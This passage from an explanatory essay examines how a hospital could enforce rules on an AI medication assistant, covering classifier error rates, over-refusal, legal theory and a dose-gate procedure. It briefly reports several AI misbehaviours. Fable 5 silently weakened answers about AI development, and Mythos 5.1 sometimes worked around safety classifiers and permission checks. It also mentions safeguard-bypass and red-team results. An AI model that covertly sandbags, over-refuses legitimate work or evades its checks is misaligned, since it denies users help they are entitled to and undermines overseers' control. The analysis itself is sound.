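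A refusal rate this low depends on the filter covering a narrow subject. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology as well, and The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the company's estimate of how often its safeguards triggered. A session can contain many queries, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the wider filter clearly interrupted far more people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

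Outside testers under contract to Anthropic have examined the safeguards on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working attack program from the model alone, although in four sessions the testers obtained one with the help of a weaker model. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad ends, and got useful information on two, both from the second set. Even with no successes on the 100 harmful questions, the same attacker's true success rate on such questions could be as high as 3 per cent.

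Figures from independent evaluators are scarcer, partly because of the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

None of these figures measures how well a classifier would apply the hospital's advice rule. Šekrst and colleagues describe Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta whose standard categories include suicide, regulated substances and illegal weapons. It could flag a cancer patient's question about morphine, but no category covers advice to change a dose. Developers can adapt the categories, though the hospital would need people who know how and a set of its own messages for testing the result.

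### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 messages to patients in a month, and 100 of them break the advice rule. The hospital installs a filter that catches 95 per cent of the forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- forbidden messages stopped: 0.95 × 100 = 95;
- permitted messages stopped: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999;
- share of blocks that are mistakes: 999 ÷ (95 + 999) = about 91 per cent.

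A supplier could honestly advertise this filter as 99 per cent accurate, because it handles about 98,996 of the 100,000 messages correctly. But of every 11 or 12 messages it blocks, only one is forbidden. The cause is rarity, as with the follow-up appointments in group B. There are 999 permitted messages for every forbidden one, so even a small error rate among them produces more blocks than the real violations do. If forbidden messages were more common, the same filter would look much better:

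| Forbidden messages in 100,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

This is a good reason to distrust a test set in which half the messages are forbidden, because about 99 per cent of the filter's blocks on it would be correct. The hospital needs the two error rates separately and an estimate of how rare violations are on its own wards. If violations were as rare as in the original example, a filter would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.095 per cent of permitted messages for fewer than half of its blocks to be mistakes. That is less than a tenth of the current filter's rate.

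A second filter can reduce the false blocks or the missed violations, depending on how the engineers combine the two. Suppose it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first:

| | Forbidden messages missed | Permitted messages blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5 | 999 | 91% |
| Block only if both filters flag the message | About 10 | About 10 | 10% |
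| Block if either filter flags it | 0.25, or one every four months | About 1,988 | 95% |

The successor to Anthropic's classifiers uses a similar idea to save money. Its probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic for closer examination, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. In 100,000 exchanges, that would mean examining about 5,500 more closely and refusing 50. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, its designers can make it very sensitive.

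A pharmacist could also do the second check. At 30 seconds per message, she would need about nine hours a month to read the 1,094 messages that the first filter flags, compared with 833 hours for all 100,000. About one in 12 of the flagged messages would be a violation, instead of one in 1,000, which should make violations easier to notice. But she would never see the five violations the first filter missed, and patients would have to wait while she checked their messages.

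### Over-refusal and who pays for it

Over-refusal means a model or its filter turns down requests it should answer. Developers measure it by sending harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counting the refusals. They can also count blocks in real traffic, but then somebody has to decide which blocks were mistakes. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had a language model pick out purely defensive work from earlier cybersecurity sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Neither method counts people who stopped asking after a few refusals.

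Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found that, on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. A better definition of what is forbidden can reduce both kinds of error. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so a less capable model answered users' everyday health questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution in August to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent.

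The developer chooses the threshold, but much of the burden falls on users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a support page for Opus 5 and 5.5, explains that classifiers check every request, along with files and search results the model reads, so a document can trigger a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the user gets no output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Biologists and security staff who need the blocked functions must apply for an exemption. In its framework for judging cybersecurity requests, Anthropic says it expects many low-risk requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction of them.

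Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, and that researchers and developers objected strongly. A user who gets a notice can at least ask someone else, and Anthropic now promises one on its support page whenever Opus 5 or 5.5 switches models, including for requests of this kind.

Over-refusal in a hospital could be dangerous. For example, a mother might ask how many paracetamol tablets are harmful to a toddler because hers has just swallowed some. A filter that mistakes her question for one about self-harm would block an answer she urgently needs. The hospital should therefore plan what happens after a block as carefully as it designs the filter, so that the system shows the emergency number and alerts a nurse whenever it blocks a message. It should also compare the rates of false blocks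 across patient groups. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages to patients who write in the local language and 3 per cent of those to other patients, the hospital has broken R4 while trying to enforce R3.

Some suppliers let the customer decide how strict a filter is. Slack, the workplace messaging service, adds written safety instructions and content filters to its AI features. Administrators can set the filters to "Maximum", "Default" or "None", for example to stop them from blocking legitimate questions about company policy. In a hospital, somebody under pressure from complaints could switch such a filter off, so the contract and the log should show who can change the setting.

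### Whether filtering counts as enforcement

Kaptein and colleagues don't count system prompt instructions or constitutional training as enforcement. Neither needs the patient's cooperation, but the model may still write the wrong thing on any given occasion.

A classifier is a technically enforced constraint if it sits outside the model and every message has to pass through it, because the software then blocks each message that scores above the threshold without anyone deciding to comply. But the rule it enforces is "no message with a score above the threshold reaches a patient", while the hospital wanted "no message with unauthorised treatment advice reaches a patient". The classifier's scores can be wrong, so it may let unauthorised advice through or block acceptable messages. Šekrst and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can guarantee Llama Guard's reliability, because it depends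 on how accurately the model applies its categories.

Unlike the pharmacy gate, a classifier is too large for anyone to verify completely, though engineers can still make sure that it always runs and that the assistant can't alter it. Even these safeguards need attention, because Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. A hospital that buys a classifier should expect it to make some errors, and should ask for its error rate and for proof that every message passes through it.

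### Layers of imperfect checks

Supporters of these methods reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic, which considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attack, combines training, classifiers, access controls and later analysis of how people use the system. If two filters each independently miss 5 per cent of forbidden messages, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent get past both and reach a patient. A third such filter would reduce that to about one in 8,000.

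The reply works only if the layers don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two filters misses five of the 100 forbidden messages, and that both miss the same four, all in Polish, because both suppliers trained their filters mainly on English. Then four messages get through instead of 0.25, and a third filter with the same gap would stop none of them. If each filter misses a share *m* of forbidden messages and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). This is 0.25 per cent with no correlation and 4 per cent in the Polish case, where *ρ* is about 0.8.

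Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that layers can differ enough for combining them to help. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the scores of their probe and a classifier were less closely related than the scores of two classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This makes sense because the probe works from the model's internal numbers, while the classifiers work from the text. But the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. They also trained the probe and the classifiers on similar examples, so both could miss attacks on a topic absent from those examples.

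Correlation between the layers' errors also depends on who is producing the forbidden messages. An assistant that makes occasional mistakes will spread them over many subjects, and different filters may catch different ones. A determined attacker looks for messages that every layer misses, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic does not predict how often he will succeed. People can add correlation too. A nurse who stops reading carefully when the filter shows a green tick will miss the same messages as the filter, which is a form of automation bias.

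Before relying on two filters, the hospital can measure how often both miss the same message. Clinicians could write 200 forbidden messages, in the languages and styles that patients encounter, and run them through both filters. If each filter misses ten and their errors are independent, they would share about one miss in every two such tests. If they share eight misses instead, the second filter adds very little, and the clinicians should find out what those eight messages have in common. If all eight are in Polish, a nurse who reads Polish would be a better second check than another filter.

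## Deciding who sets, changes and answers for technical limits

Clinicians who test a message filter may discover that it wrongly blocks patients who write in Polish, but perhaps only the supplier can correct it. The patients may not know that the filter exists. Somebody therefore needs the authority to set and change a technical limit, and the responsibility for any harm it does. Legal scholars have discussed this since the 1990s, when some began to treat software as a kind of regulation.

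### Code as regulation

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four forces regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A speed limit is law, while a speed bump is architecture. A driver can ignore the limit and risk a fine, but she has to slow down for the bump even when no police are watching. Online, software is the architecture, so the people who write it regulate everyone who uses it. Lessig worried that companies would settle questions about privacy and free speech through software, without the public debate that a new law would cause.

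Moraes takes from Lessig the idea that a state can make rules for developers and can also have its own requirements built into their code. He says Lessig treats the four forces as separate. This is a little unfair, because Lessig argued that law often works by changing the other three, as when a city council orders a speed bump.

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword is more concerned about choice. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he uses the term "technological management" for arrangements that make a forbidden act impossible, unlike rules, which people can still disobey. He fears that people who cannot do wrong also lose the chance to do right for moral reasons, or to refuse to follow an unjust rule.

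His objection concerns people's choices, so it has little force against a gate that checks only the assistant's orders. It has more force if the hospital also sends clinicians' own orders through the gate, because a doctor who believes a limit is cruel to a dying patient could then no longer act on that belief and defend herself afterwards.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, focuses on disputes about what a rule means. According to Moraes, she distinguishes two ways to put law into technology. "Legal by design" writes legal rules into code so that compliance is automatic, while "legal protection by design" preserves people's right to contest what the system does. Moraes thinks legal by design undermines the rule of law because nobody outside the software can dispute a rule, weigh it against other interests or settle the dispute.

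Moraes's example of legal protection by design is the cookie banner, the website notice that asks visitors for permission to track them. The banner limits what the website does with their data, and data protection authorities can still decide whether the banner is lawful. Moraes also cites research on banners that trick people into accepting more tracking than they need. The example is therefore better evidence for relying on outside authorities than for relying on banners. He partly acknowledges this when he writes that organisational measures will always be needed as well as code.

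Laurence Diver's book *Digisprudence* turns this concern into design requirements. Diver notes that before acting on a written rule, a person can ask what it means, whether it applies and whether to obey it. Code removes that opportunity by applying one interpretation immediately. Diver therefore wants designers to let people find out where a rule came from, what it is for and how it operates. He also wants people to have some choice, some delay before the rule takes effect, and a way to contest it.

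In the hospital, two gates could enforce the same limit but differ greatly by this standard. One shows the clinician "Order rejected, code 14", while the other shows "Held: 120 mg is above the 90 mg maximum for a child of 6 kg. The pharmacy committee set this limit on 3 March. To correct the weight or dispute the limit, call the duty pharmacist." The second message takes an engineer perhaps an hour longer to write, but it gives a clinician who knows the child weighs 16 kg a way to correct the error.

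### When an act should be impossible

Supporters of technical limits reply that some acts should be impossible. A microwave oven stops when someone opens the door, and few people would want the choice to keep it running. Brownsword himself allows for technological management that protects the basic conditions every human community depends on. The freedom to disobey also matters much less to the person who would be injured by it.

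The case for an absolute block, with no exceptions, is good when four conditions hold:

- The harm is severe and nobody can undo it.
- Almost nobody has a good reason to perform the act.
- The system can recognise the act reliably.
- Someone whom the system blocks by mistake can get what she needs another way.

An AI system that makes sexual images of real children clearly meets the first two conditions. Recognition is imperfect, but a person wrongly refused usually loses only a picture. An excessive dose can kill, and a gate can recognise it if the patient's data is right. But a cancer patient who tolerates morphine has a good reason to receive such a dose, and she can't get it if the gate blocks the only route to the pharmacy. R1 therefore calls for a gate that holds excessive orders by default but lets an authorised person release them. This gives up some certainty to avoid leaving that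 patient in pain.

### A ruling on upload filters

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a law may rely on automatic blocking. The case concerned Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes online platforms liable for copyrighted works that their users upload without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must make its "best efforts" to get permission and to keep out the particular works that copyright holders have identified. It must also quickly remove other infringing works that copyright holders report, and make its best efforts to stop people from uploading them again.

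Poland asked the Court to strike down platforms' duties to keep works out. It argued that platforms could comply only by filtering everything users wanted to upload, and that the filters would also block lawful material. Even a temporary block could last until the material was no longer of interest.

The Court agreed with much of this. It found that the directive in practice forces platforms to check uploads in advance with automatic tools, and that this restricts users' freedom of expression. IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), a post on an intellectual property law blog, adds that the Court saw no valid alternative to such tools at the time. But the Court upheld the directive because lawmakers had included enough safeguards on the filters. It also concluded that Poland's proposal to drop the duties to keep works off platforms would restrict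 users less but protect copyright less effectively.

One safeguard is that platforms need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, but must ensure that lawful works stay available. The Court repeated its earlier view that a filter violates freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications. The law also can't require a platform to block material if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to tell whether the material is unlawful. A filter can recognise a copy of a whole film, but it can't easily tell whether a video that uses part of a song is a lawful parody.

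The ruling doesn't govern a hospital's dose gate, which raises no question of copyright or free expression. But the Court's general point, that people need stronger safeguards when an automated process interferes with their rights, applies well beyond copyright. The safeguards it relied on have close counterparts in the hospital:

| Safeguard for people who upload material | Counterpart for the dose gate |
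|---|---|
| Lawful material must stay available | Patients must get doses that the rule permits, and the hospital counts those that the gate holds by mistake |
| Platforms must tell users about lawful exceptions, such as parody | Clinicians know who can authorise a higher dose |
| Copyright holders must first supply the relevant information | No limit enters the table without a medical source |
| Platforms need not block what requires an independent assessment | The gate refers unclear orders to a person |
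| Users can complain, and a person must review the decision without undue delay | Clinicians and patients can object at any hour, and a pharmacist answers |
| Users can go to an impartial body or a court | An outsider can review the hospital's answer |
| Users' organisations get information about how the filters work | Patients' groups see the figures for held orders and mistakes |

Critics doubt the safeguards will work. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that platforms will inevitably rely on error-prone filters because they are liable for infringing material they let through. The ruling gives platforms little help in choosing a filter because it sets no acceptable error rate. It also leaves open whether the national laws implementing the directive, or particular platforms' filters, respect users' rights. Every filter makes errors in hard cases, so a platform that takes its duty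 to lawful users seriously has to limit automatic blocking to obvious copies and accept that some infringing works will get through.

Complaints can't make up for a bad filter. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks 10,000 uploads in a month, 5 per cent of the affected users complain, and the platform accepts 80 per cent of the complaints. It restores 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 400 uploads, and the other 9,600 stay blocked. Patients may complain even less often than people who upload videos. A woman waiting for morphine may assume that her doctor decided against it, so the hospital has to tell her that a gate is holding the order.

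### Who has authority over the rule

Maximum doses have a fairly clear source of authority. A medicines regulator approves the maximum dose after examining trial evidence, and doctors who think the limit is wrong can publish evidence against it. The hospital's pharmacy committee adopts the limit. Its members have professional duties, and a patient can find out their names.

The principles that developers use to train language models have a weaker claim, because employees of the company that sells the model usually write them, and they cover questions that reasonable people disagree about. If a patient asks the medication assistant whether she is going to die, the model's training influences whether it answers frankly, gently avoids the question or refers her to a doctor. The hospital gets the supplier's approach with the product, even though it may never have discussed how the assistant should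 respond.

Companies can reply that they publish their principles, that customers can buy from someone else, and that no elected body has offered to write the principles for them. Publication does help, because critics can object to a principle only if they know about it. But the hospital chooses the supplier, and the patient has no say. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The experiment showed that a company can consult the public about such rules. But the company still decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and the American participants couldn't speak for patients in a Polish hospital.

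A company that can change its principles whenever it likes can weaken them, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Sealing the rules prevents this, but it can also make mistakes hard to correct. Aegis ties an agent to a cryptographically sealed policy and shuts the agent down after a confirmed violation. Mazzocchetti writes of this shutdown: "There is no appeal. No administrator can intervene." He lists the policy among the parts that cannot change once the system has started, although he explains elsewhere that validators, which are themselves software agents, can vote to amend it. When the main agent asks to adjust its ethical weightings, at least three of the five validators must approve. They judge the request by standards that somebody fixed in advance, so they will not catch a mistake in those standards.

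Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a heart drug on a Friday evening because patients have died. The gate will pass the old dose until somebody changes the limit, and the seal will protect the outdated limit as faithfully as it protected the correct one. How quickly the hospital can respond depends on how many people have to approve the change. If five people hold keys, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable that weekend, independently of the others, the choice looks like this:

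| Keys required | Chance of correcting the limit that weekend | Dishonest or careless holders who could make a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 5 |

Requiring all five keys to change a policy makes it very hard to corrupt, but it also means that nobody could correct the policy on two weekends out of three. The hospital can avoid part of this trade-off by letting one pharmacist lower a limit immediately, for up to 72 hours, while always requiring two keys to raise one. The emergency change should expire unless the committee confirms it, because lowering a limit can also hurt patients by holding doses they need.

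Mazzocchetti acknowledges that validators could collude, that an institution could capture the process, and that people still have to write the first policy, set the rules for amending it and resolve conflicts between jurisdictions. Most of the governance problem that the seal was meant to remove therefore remains.

A reliable enforcement mechanism will enforce whatever limits its controller sets. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield found in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that a small change to an ethical robot's software could make it competitive or aggressive. A dose gate could be used for other purposes just as easily. If an insurer gained control of the table of limits, it could set low maximums for expensive drugs, and the gate would hold orders above them as reliably as it holds overdoses. Nurses and patients could not tell the difference unless the hospital published each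 limit and the reason for it.

### The people a constraint still depends on

Many people have to do their jobs properly before and after the gate checks an order.

| Who | What they must do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists who write the limits | Enter the right maximum and update it | The gate consistently enforces the wrong rule |
| Nurses who record the facts | Weigh patients and enter the result correctly | The gate compares the dose with the wrong limit |
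| Engineers who install the gate | Close every other route to the pharmacy, and check again after each update | Orders reach the pharmacy without a check |
| Key holders | Refuse bad changes and be available for urgent ones | A harmful limit enters the table or stays there |
| Clinicians who answer held orders | Read the reason before they release the order | Overdoses get through with a signature |

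The importance of installing technical limits correctly is easy to underestimate. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems that the tests should have kept off limits. Even when the rule is clear, the barrier can fail because somebody has left a connection open.

People can also deliberately give a correct program false facts. Wiles, who wants more law in executable form, cites tax software as a success because most of the work is arithmetic on numbers already in digital form. He observes that people who get illegal results from such software mostly do so by manipulating how they translate real events into accounting categories. A clinician who wants to avoid the gate could likewise enter a heavier weight, or split one large order into two and book the second under another patient's name. She would have a reason to do so if managers judged her ward by how few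 of its orders the gate holds.

The clinicians who answer held orders need particular attention because a careless answer can cancel the gate's protection. The override log can reveal carelessness without a review of every case. In the hospital's trial month, the gate would have held 150 orders, of which 90 had a good medical reason and 60 were excessive. If clinicians released 140 of 150 held orders in a later month with the same mix, at most 90 of those releases could be justified, so at least 50 would be excessive.

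Even theorists who want to rely less on supervision keep a role for people. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares the usual way of correcting AI systems to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police must judge every interaction. He would rather organise a system's components so that acceptable behaviour is their most advantageous option. But he argues that people must still decide the system's basic structure, set its rules and monitor it themselves. His proposal is theoretical, and he thinks good design can make misbehaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but can't eliminate it.

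Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, starts from the premise that human law can't control machines directly, so it has to control them through rules for the people who make and use them. He considers kill switches to interrupt a machine's operation necessary but far from sufficient, and would also require people to program ethical norms into the machine. He also warns of a gap in responsibility. The law can usually hold a person responsible for programming a machine to do harm or for making a programming mistake. But when people choose only the goal and the machine chooses the means, the causal link between any of those people and the harm may break.

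For R1, the hospital can close much of this gap in advance by assigning responsibility for each part of the gate. The pharmacy committee answers for a wrong limit, and the person in charge of installation answers for any order that went around the gate. This is fair only if those people had the time and authority to do the job. Otherwise the chief pharmacist becomes a new moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

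### Law that requires technical prevention

Lawmakers can also require companies to build technical limits. In July 2026, the European Union amended Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned uses of AI, to cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and mainly target "nudification" applications, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the ban on intimate material covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity.

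The regulation's preamble explains how far the duties go. Preambles in EU law guide interpretation but don't bind anyone by themselves. A provider breaks the ban in two cases:

1. The provider intends the system to produce the forbidden material.
2. The system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

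The second case makes technical prevention a legal duty for general image generators too. The preamble lists measures that could satisfy this duty, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, restricting use and detecting abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must account for foreseeable ways of getting around the measures without significant technical modification. The ban applies to people and organisations using a system only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, so producing it by accident doesn't break the ban.

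The word "reproducible" matters here because a determined user can try many times. Suppose a filter stops 99.5 per cent of attempts to make a forbidden image. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, a user who tries 200 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of getting at least one image. A provider that relied on the filter alone would do badly by this measure. If it suspended accounts after five blocked attempts, the chance per account would fall to about 2.5 per cent, though a user could open more accounts.

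Before the EU adopted the bans, AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, warned about their effect on open-source systems, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse a system or break its safeguards. The final preamble partly addresses this concern by requiring only reasonable measures and letting a provider's corrective duties depend on how the provider released the system. But developers can't take back copies of a model's files after publishing them, so it is still unclear what correction will mean in practice.

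The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and added them through the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned uses. The rush also left a gap in official guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned uses do not cover the new bans. Providers therefore have to judge what is "adequate" without them, while facing the highest fines in the Act. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities will also be able to take unsafe products off the market.

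These penalties give providers a strong reason to block too much. The preamble exempts lawful material such as cartoonish images and medical uses, including mammograms, where the patient consents or, in an emergency, cannot consent. But a cautious provider might block every image of a breast, and a hospital's anatomy software would stop working. Article 17 of the copyright directive addresses this problem by requiring platforms to keep lawful material available and to handle complaints. The safeguards listed in the AI Act amendment's preamble include procedures for reporting forbidden material but none for users whose lawful requests a system refuses.

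The EU argues that the bans are a proportionate limit on freedom of expression because they are narrow and require only reasonable measures. That seems right for the harm they target, which meets most of the conditions for an absolute block. The justification would be stronger if providers also had to publish how often they wrongly refuse lawful requests and give users a way to object.

### A procedure for R1

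The hospital can combine these safeguards in a six-part procedure for the dose gate. The times and numbers are suggestions, which a hospital should adapt to its staff and patients.

1. Published rule. The hospital publishes R1 in plain language, along with the limits, their medical sources, the exceptions and the date of the last change. Staff and patients can read it without asking anyone. The version in ordinary language and the version in code carry the same number, and a pharmacist and an engineer both sign that they match.

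2. Named owner. The chief pharmacist answers for the limits, and a named engineer answers for the gate and the connections around it. Each has a deputy for nights and holidays. Both can stop the assistant from issuing orders without asking the managers who bought it.

3. Appeal. Whenever the gate holds an order, the clinician sees the reason and can reach a duty pharmacist, who answers within 15 minutes. If the delay affects the patient, the clinician tells her. A patient or clinician who rejects the final answer can take the case to a reviewer outside the pharmacy, and the procedure doesn't limit anyone's right to go to court.

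4. Logged emergency override. If waiting would endanger the patient, a clinician can release a single order by identifying herself and entering a reason. A second clinician confirms it, in advance if there is time and otherwise within an hour. The override covers one dose and then expires. The assistant must have no access to the override, or it could release its own orders.

5. Amendment. The pharmacy committee reviews held orders, overrides and incident reports every month. Two key holders must approve any higher limit or new exception, and engineers test it on past orders before it takes effect. One pharmacist can lower a limit at once for up to 72 hours. The hospital keeps every old version, so that an investigator can find out which rule applied on a given day.

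6. Outside audit. Once a year, an auditor who has no financial tie to the supplier submits test orders above the limits and looks for routes around the gate. She also reweighs a sample of patients, checks a sample of the orders that passed, and compares overrides and false blocks between patient groups. The hospital publishes her findings and its response.

The auditor needs to submit enough test orders to estimate how often the gate misses an excessive one. If she submits 300 excessive orders and the gate holds them all, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of orders like those. If she submits only ten and it holds them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The software must withdraw every test order before it can reach a patient, as with the planted errors that test clinicians.

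Suppose the assistant orders morphine at two in the morning for a man with advanced cancer, and the gate holds the order because it exceeds the standard maximum. The duty doctor reads the reason and sees from the patient's record that he has taken similar doses for months. The pharmacist is dealing with another emergency and doesn't answer. The doctor uses the override, a colleague confirms it, and the man gets one dose. In the morning, a specialist authorises the dose for this patient, so the gate will pass the next order without an override.

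At the end of the month, the committee finds that 40 of the 90 false blocks involved patients like him. It adds an exception for patients with a documented tolerance to morphine, which would reduce the monthly holds from 150 to 110 and raise the share that are real overdoses from 40 to 55 per cent. But the exception depends on a new entry in the patient's record, and a wrong entry could let a lethal dose through, so the committee requires a specialist to make the entry and asks the auditor to check a sample in her next audit.
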